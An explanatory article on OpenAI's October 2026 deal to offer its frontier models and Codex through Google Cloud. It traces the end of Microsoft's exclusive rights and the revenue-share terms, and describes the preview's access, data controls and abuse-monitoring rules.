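# OpenAI's models and Codex on Google Cloud: the October 2026 deal and the end of Microsoft's exclusivity

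## What did OpenAI and Google announce in October 2026?

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Google Cloud, the part of Google that rents computing power and software to businesses, announced that Google Cloud's customers would be able to buy OpenAI's most capable AI models from Google. They would also be able to use those models with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Google sells the same customers its own rival models, called Gemini. The deal became possible on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to make Microsoft's exclusive license to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive.

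### What the companies promised

In a post titled *OpenAI models are coming to Google Cloud*, OpenAI said it would bring its frontier models, meaning its most capable models or those close to them, and "agentic workflows" for Codex to Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models from Google and other developers. In an agentic workflow, the model works through a job in many steps, reading files and running tools.

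Customers would pay through Google Cloud Marketplace, Google's shop for other companies' software. Those who had contracted to spend a minimum amount with Google could count the purchases toward it. OpenAI also expected its models to arrive "soon" in two Google products. One is Antigravity, a development tool in which AI agents write and test software. The other is the Gemini Agent, which Google sells to organizations for general work.

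In October, Google opened a private preview of three OpenAI models to customers it approved. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists them as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Approved customers could build and test software with the models but could not yet put it into production, meaning the live systems a business depends on. OpenAI planned general availability, which is release to all customers with support for production use, "in the coming weeks". It gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026).

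Some coverage, including Google's own, overstated how available the models were. Slashdot's headline, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026), used "now" where OpenAI had written "are coming". In Google's monthly recap, *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*, Morange called Google Cloud "now the only hyperscale cloud provider" with all three leading closed models, but did not mention that access to OpenAI's still required approval. (The developer of a closed model sells access to it but keeps its files private.) Most Google Cloud customers had been promised access soon but could not yet use OpenAI's models.

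Newsroom America's *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026) includes statements from an executive at each company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, described the partnership as a step toward "making our most capable models and Codex available where customers are already building". Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, said customers would have a broad selection of models, including OpenAI's, so that they "can choose the right model for any given job" and get good quality at lower cost. Pogorelec gave the example of a customer-service assistant that might use a quick, cheap model to sort incoming messages and a more capable one to look into complicated complaints.

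Kurian had made the same point to Reuters before, saying that Google Cloud was an open platform and would take any model developers liked, according to *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* (Hu, 2026). Neither executive mentioned what the two companies would pay each other.

### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider rents out computing power and storage in its data centers. Instead of buying servers, a business can keep its databases, documents and applications on the provider's machines. It pays for what it uses and controls access through the provider's accounts and permissions. The largest providers are called hyperscalers, and the three relevant here are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

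Hyperscalers also sell access to AI models. Developers first train a model, which takes a great deal of computing over weeks or months. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and this is what businesses buy. They usually access it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program can send requests to another. The customer's software sends text to an address on the provider's network, along with a key that identifies the account. The model stays in the data center, where the provider's servers run it on the text and send back an answer. The provider charges by the number of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, in the text sent and returned.

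OpenAI sells access to its models through its own API to almost anyone with a credit card. Why would a company buy the same model from Google?

Data is a large part of why a business might want to buy a model from its existing cloud provider. A model is most useful to a business when it can read the business's own material, such as contracts, support tickets, source code or patient records, and some of that material travels with every request. If a new supplier sells the model, the customer has to check that supplier's security, sign another contract and set up a second system of permissions. Much of this work is already done if the seller is the cloud provider that stores the material. In its post, OpenAI made this case particularly for regulated industries, where a company has to control who can reach sensitive data and how they use it. Microsoft had made nearly the same case in September,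 when it began offering GPT-6 Astra on Azure and argued that AI projects often slow down over identity, networking, governance, data handling and compliance.

These arguments come from the sellers, but they have some outside support. In *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, Fried (2026) quoted Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, as saying that many Google Cloud customers want OpenAI's models without moving their data. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, had reported the same wish among AWS customers in the spring. The demand seems real, but nobody outside the companies can say how large it is. Fried noted that neither Amazon nor OpenAI has published a figure for the extra business their own arrangement brought in.

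Buying OpenAI's models through Google Cloud can also simplify purchasing. Large customers often sign contracts committing them to spend a minimum sum with a cloud provider over a set period, known as committed spend, usually in return for better prices. Suppose a retailer has promised Google Cloud $10 million over three years but has used only $8 million near the end of the term. It owes the remaining $2 million either way. If it buys OpenAI's models through Google Cloud Marketplace, it can pay for them out of that $2 million, and the charge appears on the Google Cloud invoice its accounts department already handles. Buying the same models directly from OpenAI would require new money and probably a new round of approvals.

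OpenAI had made a similar offer in June 2026 through Oracle, a smaller cloud provider. It announced in *Access OpenAI models and Codex through your Oracle cloud commitment* (OpenAI, 2026) that Oracle customers would be able to spend their existing credits on OpenAI's models, and advertised this as a way to avoid "creating a new purchasing path".

### Codex, Model Garden and Antigravity

The announcement includes Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and Codex reads the code, changes it and runs the tests. Developers use it from a command line, a desktop app and other interfaces. In a May 2026 post on its partnership with the computer maker Dell, OpenAI (2026) said that more than 4 million developers used Codex every week. It said they used it for code review, test coverage and handling outages, among other uses, and that some teams had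 begun to use Codex-powered agents for work outside programming, such as preparing reports.

Pogorelec described developers in the preview running the command-line and desktop versions of Codex on their own computers and connecting them to Google's platform, which handled the inference. In the preview, at least, Google's data centers ran the model but not the Codex agent itself.

Customers can find the models in Model Garden. Morange counts more than 200 models on Google Cloud's AI platform, from Google and others, including some that anyone may download. Google Cloud had already supported gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with freely downloadable weights, since 2025, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's frontier models were new to the platform, since a cloud provider can sell them only with OpenAI's consent because OpenAI doesn't release their weights.

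Google's Antigravity does much the same job as Codex, so OpenAI's promise to put its models there means a developer could use an OpenAI model inside a product that competes with OpenAI's own. Google had already added two Claude models from Anthropic, another rival developer, to Antigravity for its cloud customers that month. It had begun including the tool in eligible business subscriptions in August. In October, adding OpenAI's models was still a plan with no date, and the two companies described it slightly differently. OpenAI named Antigravity and the "Gemini Agent", while Google, in Pogorelec's account, named Antigravity and "Gemini for business".

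### The order of events

OpenAI has made two kinds of deals with cloud providers. In a compute deal, OpenAI rents machines to run its own services, while in a distribution deal, the cloud provider sells OpenAI's models to other businesses. OpenAI has made one of each with Google, about a year and a half apart.

- January 2025: Microsoft's Azure stops being the only provider of data-center infrastructure to OpenAI.
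- May 2025: OpenAI and Google finalize a compute deal. Reuters reports it in June, and OpenAI lists Google among its cloud partners in July.
- 27 April 2026: Microsoft and OpenAI amend their agreement. Microsoft's license becomes non-exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud.
- 28 April 2026: AWS announces a limited preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, its service for AI models.
- 8 September 2026: AWS makes GPT-6 Astra generally available on Bedrock.
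- 21 October 2026: OpenAI and Google Cloud announce their distribution deal, and Google opens its private preview.

The first two dates come from The Star's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025), and the September date comes from AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

Microsoft's exclusivity ended in April, when Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract while it was still in force. Hu wrote that the exclusive arrangement "expired" that month, which could suggest that the contract had simply run out. The October deal used a freedom that OpenAI already had, and AWS had been the first to use it, one day after the amendment. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same list of changes under nearly the same title. Under those changes, Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through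 2032.

The 2025 compute deal also causes confusion. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), published on the day of the amendment, correctly noted that OpenAI already had deals with both AWS and Google Cloud. But under the 2025 deal, Google supplied computing capacity for OpenAI's own products. Some ChatGPT answers that year may have come from Google data centers, but Google Cloud customers still could not buy OpenAI's frontier models from Google.

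OpenAI's post on the Google partnership still named Microsoft as its primary cloud partner, the phrase both companies had used in April. Microsoft gets at least one advantage from that position under the April terms, which say that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the capabilities they need.

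## How did Microsoft's exclusive rights work, and how did they end?

Microsoft held three exclusive rights over OpenAI's business and gave them up at different times. News reports often call all three "the exclusivity", which makes it hard to see how OpenAI could rent machines from Google in 2025 while Google still couldn't sell OpenAI's frontier models.

One right required OpenAI to train and run its models in Microsoft's data centers. Another was a license to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), such as the files that make up a trained model and the code that runs it. The license let Microsoft build OpenAI's technology into its own products, including its Copilot assistant, and OpenAI could not grant the same rights to a competitor. Microsoft's exclusivity also covered OpenAI's API, which ran on Azure. OpenAI could sell API access itself, but no other cloud provider could offer it.

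In early 2025, a bank that wanted to use an OpenAI frontier model could buy access from Microsoft or from OpenAI, and either way its requests went to Azure. Google Cloud could not sell the model, even if Google had machines free to run it.

| Date | Computing for OpenAI | License to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exclusive to Microsoft | Microsoft is "preferred partner" | Not yet launched |
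| September 2020 | Exclusive to Microsoft | Exclusive for one model, GPT-3 | OpenAI sells it directly |
| January 2025 | Microsoft gets first refusal on new capacity | Continues through 2030 | Exclusive to Azure |
| October 2025 | No first refusal | Exclusive until AGI, access through 2032 | Exclusive to Azure until AGI, with exceptions |
| April 2026 | Microsoft is "primary cloud partner" | Non-exclusive through 2032 | Any cloud |

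### From the first investment to 2023

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed the money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs, but would have changed its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for selling them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI then described as a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. Microsoft (2019) also called the commercial arrangement "preferred" and used "exclusive" only for the computing.

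The license became exclusive in September 2020, when Microsoft (2020) announced that it was teaming up with OpenAI "to exclusively license" a single language model, GPT-3. Microsoft's exclusive right was to the technology itself. OpenAI (2020) announced the license the same day, under a title without the word "exclusive", and said it would keep offering GPT-3 and future models through the API it had launched that June. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) also pointed out that developers could still use GPT-3 by sending requests to OpenAI.

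In January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment", following earlier investments in 2019 and 2021. Each company could sell the resulting technology independently. OpenAI said Azure would remain the exclusive cloud provider for all its work "across our research, API and products". That clause covered both computing and the API, which may be why people confuse the two. If every request to an OpenAI model has to go to Azure, another cloud provider can't run a copy of the model and sell access to it.

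The arrangement helped Microsoft win cloud customers. For the first three years of the AI boom, customers who wanted OpenAI's latest models took their business to Microsoft instead of Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026).

### Microsoft loosens its hold on computing

Microsoft relaxed the computing right first. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project. Microsoft said the same day that it would no longer be OpenAI's only supplier of new computing capacity. It would instead have a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to supply any new capacity before going to anyone else. Microsoft had also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training.

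Much of the agreement stayed the same, although GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, wrote that Microsoft tried to play down the change. Microsoft (2025) listed its rights to OpenAI's IP, the API's exclusivity to Azure and the companies' revenue sharing as separate items that would all continue under a contract running through 2030. In a revenue share, one company pays the other a fixed percentage of its revenue, and at that time each company paid the other. OpenAI also promised to buy more from Azure.

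This change allowed OpenAI to make its compute deal with Google a few months later, since renting Google's machines only required Microsoft to relax its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft still had exclusive rights to the API, so OpenAI could not yet distribute its models through Google.

### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025, as OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft gave OpenAI the support it wanted for the restructuring and afterwards held about 27% of the new company, a stake the two companies valued at roughly $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which had created new shares for other investors, Microsoft's share would have been 32.5%. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, according to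 Fortune (2025).

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on computing, so OpenAI could now rent machines from anyone without first offering Microsoft the business. OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Less than a week later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had signed a $38 billion compute deal with Amazon.

OpenAI (2025) said Microsoft would keep "exclusive IP rights and Azure API exclusivity until Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). The exclusivity therefore had no fixed end date, since no one knew when or whether AGI would arrive. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI.

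Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether AGI had arrived. It had publicly defined AGI as a system that could do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human, a definition that leaves much open to dispute. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, since a declaration could end or change Microsoft's rights. The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. Verification would end the revenue share and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, although that access would end in 2030 in any case.

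Several smaller terms loosened the arrangement further:

- OpenAI could sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud.
- It could release models with downloadable weights if they met certain capability criteria.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners.
- OpenAI could develop some products jointly with other companies. If such a product was an API, it had to stay on Azure, but any other kind of product could run on any cloud.

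The rule about joint products depended on what counted as an API. Amazon and OpenAI tested it within four months.

### Amazon's investment and the threat of a lawsuit

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front and $35 billion to follow once certain conditions were met. OpenAI (2026) announced two products for AWS customers. One was a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which OpenAI and Amazon would build together and offer on Bedrock. The other was Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build and manage teams of AI agents. AWS would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier.

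The word "stateful" mattered because of Microsoft's contract. In a stateless API call, an application sends a prompt and gets a response, and the connection ends. For the model to take account of an earlier exchange, the application has to send that text again. A stateful system retains context and earlier work and can act across several tools, according to GeekWire's article on Amazon's regulatory filings.

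In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider for stateless APIs (Microsoft, 2026). If OpenAI's work with Amazon led to any stateless calls to OpenAI's models, those calls would run on Azure. Frontier would also run on Azure, even when AWS sold it. The companies added that deals like Amazon's "were always contemplated under our agreements".

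This arrangement was awkward because an agent with a memory still has to send text to a model and get text back at every step. If those steps counted as stateless calls, an AWS customer's agent would keep its memory in Amazon's data centers but send each question to Microsoft's, which would have defeated much of the purpose of buying from AWS. If they did not count, Amazon could sell much of what Microsoft had thought was exclusive to Azure. The companies never said publicly how they would classify these steps.

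The disagreement became public in March, when the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI (Tanna, 2026, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*). The dispute was over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS when its contract required access to its models to go through Azure. Microsoft executives reportedly thought the plan wasn't feasible and would break the spirit of the agreement, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times.

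That account came from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Publicly, Microsoft said it was confident that OpenAI would meet its obligations, according to Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026). BTW Media found no public court filing. The companies were reportedly in talks to settle the matter before Frontier launched, and the amendment came less than six weeks after the story.

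TechRepublic's *AWS to Resell OpenAI Products After Microsoft Loses Exclusive License* speculated that ending Microsoft's exclusivity may have been one of the conditions for the remaining $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI. The filings neither confirm this nor rule it out. GeekWire found that Amazon had redacted the milestone that would oblige it to invest the rest, along with the events that could cancel the commitment. The $35 billion also depended on a collaboration agreement that Amazon and OpenAI have not published. OpenAI clearly had a strong reason to settle with Microsoft, since a lawsuit would have threatened its work with Amazon, but the evidence that Amazon's investment depended on ending exclusivity is much weaker.

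### The April 2026 amendment, term by term

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the amendment on 27 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling them. The companies' list of terms supports this account but includes several other changes.

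Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". The title's one concrete benefit is that Azure gets OpenAI's products first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" what they need. Read literally, this exception applies only if Microsoft both lacks a capability and decides not to provide it. Foley's paraphrase, "unable or unwilling", is broader because it would free OpenAI whenever Microsoft refused. The companies also did not define "first", so the term might guarantee Azure a head start of months or only an hour.

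OpenAI can now "serve all its products to customers across any cloud provider". Google's distribution deal depends on this change, which ended the API's exclusivity to Azure and made the argument over stateful and stateless products irrelevant. Axios' *OpenAI's new Microsoft deal opens door to Amazon* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, promised OpenAI's models on Bedrock "in the coming weeks" on the day of the announcement.

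Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, the date set in October, and can continue building Copilot with OpenAI's technology. But the license is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can now grant similar rights to others. In April the companies did not mention Microsoft's separate access to OpenAI's research methods or the $250 billion Azure commitment, so the public can't tell whether the amendment changed either.

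Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue when a business buys an OpenAI model from Azure. The companies have not published the percentage Microsoft used to pay.

OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before. The payments run through 2030 but stop early if they reach a total cap. They are also "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) describes as an apparent reference to the AGI clause. Axios reported that the new deal scrapped that clause. Under the earlier October agreement, the payments were due to end when the expert panel verified AGI. The change protects Microsoft because an AGI declaration in 2027, for example, would no longer end the payments.

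Microsoft remains a major shareholder, so it benefits when OpenAI does well on a competitor's cloud. CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*, citing the New York Times, valued the stake at more than $135 billion, but that was close to the October figure, and OpenAI had since raised $122 billion at a higher price. Investors valued the company at $730 billion before that round and $852 billion after it. Microsoft had not joined the round when Amazon's investment was announced, though it reportedly still had the option. If it bought nothing and OpenAI issued no other shares, its 27% stake would have shrunk to about 23%, worth around $197 billion on paper.

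OpenAI gained the right to sell anywhere and a cap on what it owes Microsoft. In return, it lost Microsoft's payments and the chance to end its own payments by reaching AGI. Microsoft lost its advantage over other hyperscalers and any revenue share above the cap. But it keeps more of the revenue from its own sales, and its income no longer depends on an expert panel's decision about AGI. It also avoided defending its exclusivity in court against a company it partly owns.

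The exclusivity was probably worth less to Microsoft by April than in 2023. OpenAI could already rent computing from anyone and put some products on other clouds, and Amazon was about to test how far that permission went. But Microsoft still gave up something valuable, because the ordinary API had remained exclusive to Azure.

Hu's word "expired" doesn't fit the October terms either. Under those terms, the exclusivity would end when AGI was reached and had no expiry date, and the companies did not say in April that AGI had been reached.

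### How much OpenAI still owes Microsoft

Neither company has published the percentage or the cap. Reporters have put them at 20% and $38 billion.

The Information, a technology news site, reported both figures. On 11 May 2026, its reporters Sri Muppidi and Aaron Holmes wrote that OpenAI had originally agreed to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which could have come to $135 billion through 2030 if OpenAI met its long-term goals. They reported that the new deal would save OpenAI $97 billion, which leaves $38 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) is not a second confirmation of the cap, because it relied on The Information, which had cited one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Ars Technica reported the 20% share on the day of the amendment, but not the size of the cap.

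If both figures are right, the payments stop when 20% of OpenAI's covered revenue adds up to $38 billion:

$38 billion ÷ 0.20 = $190 billion

OpenAI would owe 20% of covered revenue until that revenue totaled $190 billion or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

The cap therefore matters only if OpenAI grows quickly. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would take in about $106 billion from May 2026 to the end of 2030 and owe Microsoft about $21 billion, well below the cap. To reach the cap, it would need $190 billion of revenue over that period, or about $41 billion a year. The $135 billion estimate implies about $675 billion of revenue, so OpenAI would save $97 billion only if it met very ambitious goals. PitchBook estimated the effect of the change at $70 billion to $97 billion and called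 the cap OpenAI's most important financial event before going public.

The $190 billion figure also assumes that only payments made since the amendment count toward the cap. If payments made before April 2026 also count, OpenAI will reach the cap sooner. The companies have not published a full definition of covered revenue, which could include sales through Google Cloud.

The $38 billion cap has no known connection to OpenAI's November 2025 deal to pay Amazon the same amount for computing power.

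A cap could help OpenAI make its case to investors, as Reuters noted, because it limits how much future revenue will go to Microsoft. OpenAI had hoped for similar relief before. An earlier article by Muppidi and Holmes, *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners*, described savings from a lower share, whereas the April amendment kept the percentage and limited the total.

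The actual figures may appear in OpenAI's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a public offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had moved the offering to the first half of 2027.

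## What can a Google Cloud customer use, and who runs it?

Google Cloud customers can use three OpenAI models, but only for testing and only with Google's approval. Those were the terms when the private preview opened on 21 October 2026, and as of 5 December neither company appears to have announced general availability. The companies haven't said who operates the system that runs the models. The choice of operator can determine who handles a customer's data and which features the customer gets.

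### The three models

Google recommends each model for a different kind of work, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). GPT-6 Astra is for demanding coding, research and professional work, and for "computer use", in which a model operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Google says GPT-6.1 Sol is nearly as intelligent as Astra and costs less. GPT-6 Luna is a fast, cheap model for everyday work.

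Each model's name indicates its level of capability and price, and the number is its version, so Sol can have a higher number than the more capable Astra. Google's preview began with the older version of Astra because OpenAI had pulled GPT-6.1 Astra.

On AWS, GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 1 million tokens of input per request, or very roughly 750,000 English words. Google's limits could differ, since a cloud provider can add its own. For example, Google caps requests to the Claude models it runs at 30 MB, and a customer sending many images might hit that cap well before reaching the token limit.

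### What the private preview allows

Businesses could request access through a form linked from OpenAI's post. An approved insurer, for example, could let its developers test Astra on old claims and its staff try the results, but it could not use the preview to answer real policyholders.

Slashdot's headline left out this restriction, as did Radar Digital's, *Google Cloud now offers OpenAI models for businesses* (2026), although the Radar Digital article mentioned the private preview. AWS had already been selling GPT-6 Astra for production use for six weeks when the preview opened.

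Pogorelec quoted one company, Box, which stores and manages files for businesses and expects to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers through Google Cloud. Its vice president of AI products, Yashodha Bhavnani, gave Google's security and compliance features as a reason. Box can't offer the models this way until they are generally available or it has a special arrangement with Google.

### The path of one request

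Google sells many outside developers' models as managed services, so customers don't have to set up servers. Customers send requests to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud's service for running AI models and agents, instead of to the model's developer.

Google has described the OpenAI setup only in outline, mentioning isolated gateways, dedicated infrastructure and a unified audit log. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* explains in more detail how credentials and permissions work for Claude on the same platform. OpenAI's models probably work similarly.

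Suppose an insurer's claims application asks GPT-6 Astra to summarize a damage report:

1. Before the first request, an employee with authority to bind the company accepts Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum in Model Garden. The company has to do this once for each project, the unit into which Google Cloud customers divide their work.
2. The application identifies itself with Google Cloud credentials, so it needs no separate OpenAI key.
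3. It sends the damage report and its instructions to an address on Google's network.
4. Google's identity and access management system, known as IAM, checks that the application has permission to call the model. Google also checks any limits the insurer has set on where its data may travel.
5. A gateway passes the request to the model, which runs on Google Cloud infrastructure.
6. The model writes the summary, and Google sends it back to the application.
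7. Google records the call in an audit log. It also stores the text of the request and the answer for a limited time so that it can check for abuse.

An audit log helps a company find out which account called a model and when, but it doesn't necessarily include the conversation. For the Claude models that Google runs, customers can turn on a separate service that saves prompts and answers for their own use. Anthropic recommends keeping at least the last 30 days of these records.

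"Dedicated" infrastructure could mean machines reserved for OpenAI's models or machines reserved for a single customer. The published descriptions don't specify which, and a security team would want to know before sending sensitive material.

### Controls on the customer's data

The limits in step 4 come from Google's VPC (virtual private cloud) Service Controls. IAM controls who may use a service, while VPC Service Controls let a customer set a perimeter around its projects and services and restrict what crosses it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe a perimeter as a way to reduce the risk of data exfiltration, which means copying data out without permission.

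For example, an employee of the insurer may have permission to read claims files. If the employee tries to copy them to a personal Google Cloud project, IAM might allow it, but the perimeter can block the transfer because that project is outside it. The perimeter can also block someone using a valid stolen credential from an outside network. The perimeter can't stop a model from giving a wrong answer or showing an authorized user something the application should have withheld.

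Google has also promised to keep prompts, context and answers within the customer's designated data boundaries and not to use them to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI companies build products on. This should reassure a company worried that its contracts might turn up in a later version of Gemini or GPT, but the promise not to train on the data doesn't rule out storing it.

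Google listed two further protections as "coming soon" in October:

- **Zero data retention** means that the provider keeps no copy of a prompt or answer once it has handled the request.
- **Confidential Compute** protects data while a computer is working on it. Cloud providers routinely encrypt data on disks and on the network, but a processor normally has to work on it unencrypted. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the data in memory encrypted and closed to other software on the machine, including the cloud provider's own.

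A hospital or bank whose rules require either protection would have had to wait, even if Google had approved it for the preview.

### Who checks for misuse

By late November, Google had published rules for monitoring how customers use OpenAI's models. They appear in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, a page of documentation on abuse monitoring. Google puts all versions of GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna in a category called "Advanced AI", along with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. (Terra was not among the three models in the October preview, and its place on this list doesn't show that customers can use it.)

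Google logs every prompt and response for models in this category and keeps them for up to 30 days. Automated tools from both Google and the model's developer search the logs for signs of abuse. Google employees may read prompts that the tools flag and may ask the customer to explain them. If the abuse is severe or continues, Google can suspend the customer's access to the AI platform or to all of Google Cloud.

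This is stricter than Google's rules for many of its own models. For those outside its frontier category, Google may log prompts only if its automated tools detect something suspicious. Customers who negotiated a master agreement with Google Cloud, instead of accepting its online terms, are exempt from even that logging by default. A company with such an agreement could therefore go from no abuse logging to having every request logged by switching from an older Gemini model to GPT-6 Astra.

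Google logs prompts and responses for some of its newest models, which it calls "Google Frontier Models". But it keeps those logs inside the customer's environment, and its staff do not review them if the customer has a master agreement.

The logs for OpenAI's models stay in the region the customer chose, and Google applies VPC Service Controls to them. But Google doesn't encrypt them with customer-managed keys, so a customer can't make the logs unreadable by revoking a key.

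What OpenAI can see is less clear. Google's rules allow the model's developer to run automated tools on the logs, but they don't specify where those tools run or whether any text leaves Google's systems. Anthropic requires customers using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to share their data with it for abuse monitoring. Google lists no such requirement for OpenAI's models. This suggests that OpenAI receives no copies, but the evidence is weak because the contracts might cover data sharing elsewhere.

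Customers can avoid the logging only through zero data retention. Google grants this for particular projects if the model's developer approves, and only some developers offer it. The documentation doesn't name OpenAI as one of them. A company can prevent its staff from accepting these terms on its behalf by limiting who has the required permission or by blocking the models in Model Garden.

### Why the operator matters

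Digital Matters found that neither Google nor OpenAI had said who operates the serving system day to day. The models run on Google's infrastructure either way, but the operator matters to customers, as Anthropic's Claude models show.

Google Cloud had already been selling a version of Claude that Google runs. On 22 October, the day after the OpenAI announcement, Anthropic released a second version that it runs itself. Customers reach both through Google Cloud and pay for both on their Google invoice. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* states that inference for the version it manages also takes place on Google Cloud. The main differences are in data handling and features:

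| | Claude run by Google | Claude run by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Data processor | Google | Anthropic |
| Features | Lacks some of Anthropic's tools | Full set, available at launch |
| Access | Google Cloud credentials | Google Cloud credentials |
| Data location | Customer can choose a broad area or, for older models, one region | Not advertised as a benefit |

A data processor is a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. If the insurer uses the version Google runs, it can rely on the data agreement it probably already has with Google. If it uses the version Anthropic runs, its privacy team also has to review Anthropic, which removes part of the advantage of buying through an existing supplier.

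*Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) calls the version of Claude run by Google "in-boundary". *谷歌云开放Anthropic托管Claude部署选项，企业可在模型发布首日使用最新版* (金融界, 2026), a machine-written news summary from a Chinese financial site, says that version has VPC Service Controls, customer-managed encryption keys and a choice of data location in the US, the European Union or Asia-Pacific. For the version run by Anthropic, it mentions only Google's access management, audit logs and billing. So a model can run on Google's infrastructure without all of Google's data protections.

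In return, customers of the version run by Anthropic get more features. In the version run by Google, Claude can't use Anthropic's tools for running code or fetching web pages, and customers can't use Anthropic's service for large batches of requests or Claude Managed Agents. A developer who needs these features has to build a substitute or choose the version run by Anthropic. One customer that Anthropic quotes picked Anthropic's new version partly because it wanted new features "on day one".

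But customers of the Google-run version don't necessarily wait longer for new models. Google made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available on 9 November, the day Anthropic released it.

Most of the evidence suggests Google runs the OpenAI models too. Customers call them through Google's APIs, Google offers VPC Service Controls for them, and Google's staff handle suspected abuse. This arrangement closely resembles the Claude service that Google runs. *Google Cloud expands Claude support on Agent Platform* (Mitchell, 2026) describes that service as using the same access policies, network controls and logging as a customer's other Google Cloud services. There is also a precedent at AWS, which says its own Bedrock inference engine serves GPT-6 Astra.

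If Google runs the service, customers should expect strong data controls, but some features of OpenAI's own API might be missing or arrive late. The companies could also have split the work. For example, OpenAI might maintain the software that runs its models while Google maintains the machines and the gateway. Until they publish the arrangement, a customer would have to check its contract.

### Prices, regions and availability in December

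Google and OpenAI published no prices for the models on Google Cloud when the preview opened. The closest available guide is what other sellers charge. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices starting at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (Vercel is a web-hosting company that also sells access to AI models.) At those rates, summarizing a damage report of 20,000 tokens in 1,000 tokens would cost:

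(20,000 × $10 + 1,000 × $50) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.25

The insurer would pay about $2,500 for 10,000 such reports. Google could charge more or less, and the price might depend on location. Google charges 10% more for the Claude models it runs if the customer wants requests to stay in one region or in a broader area such as the European Union.

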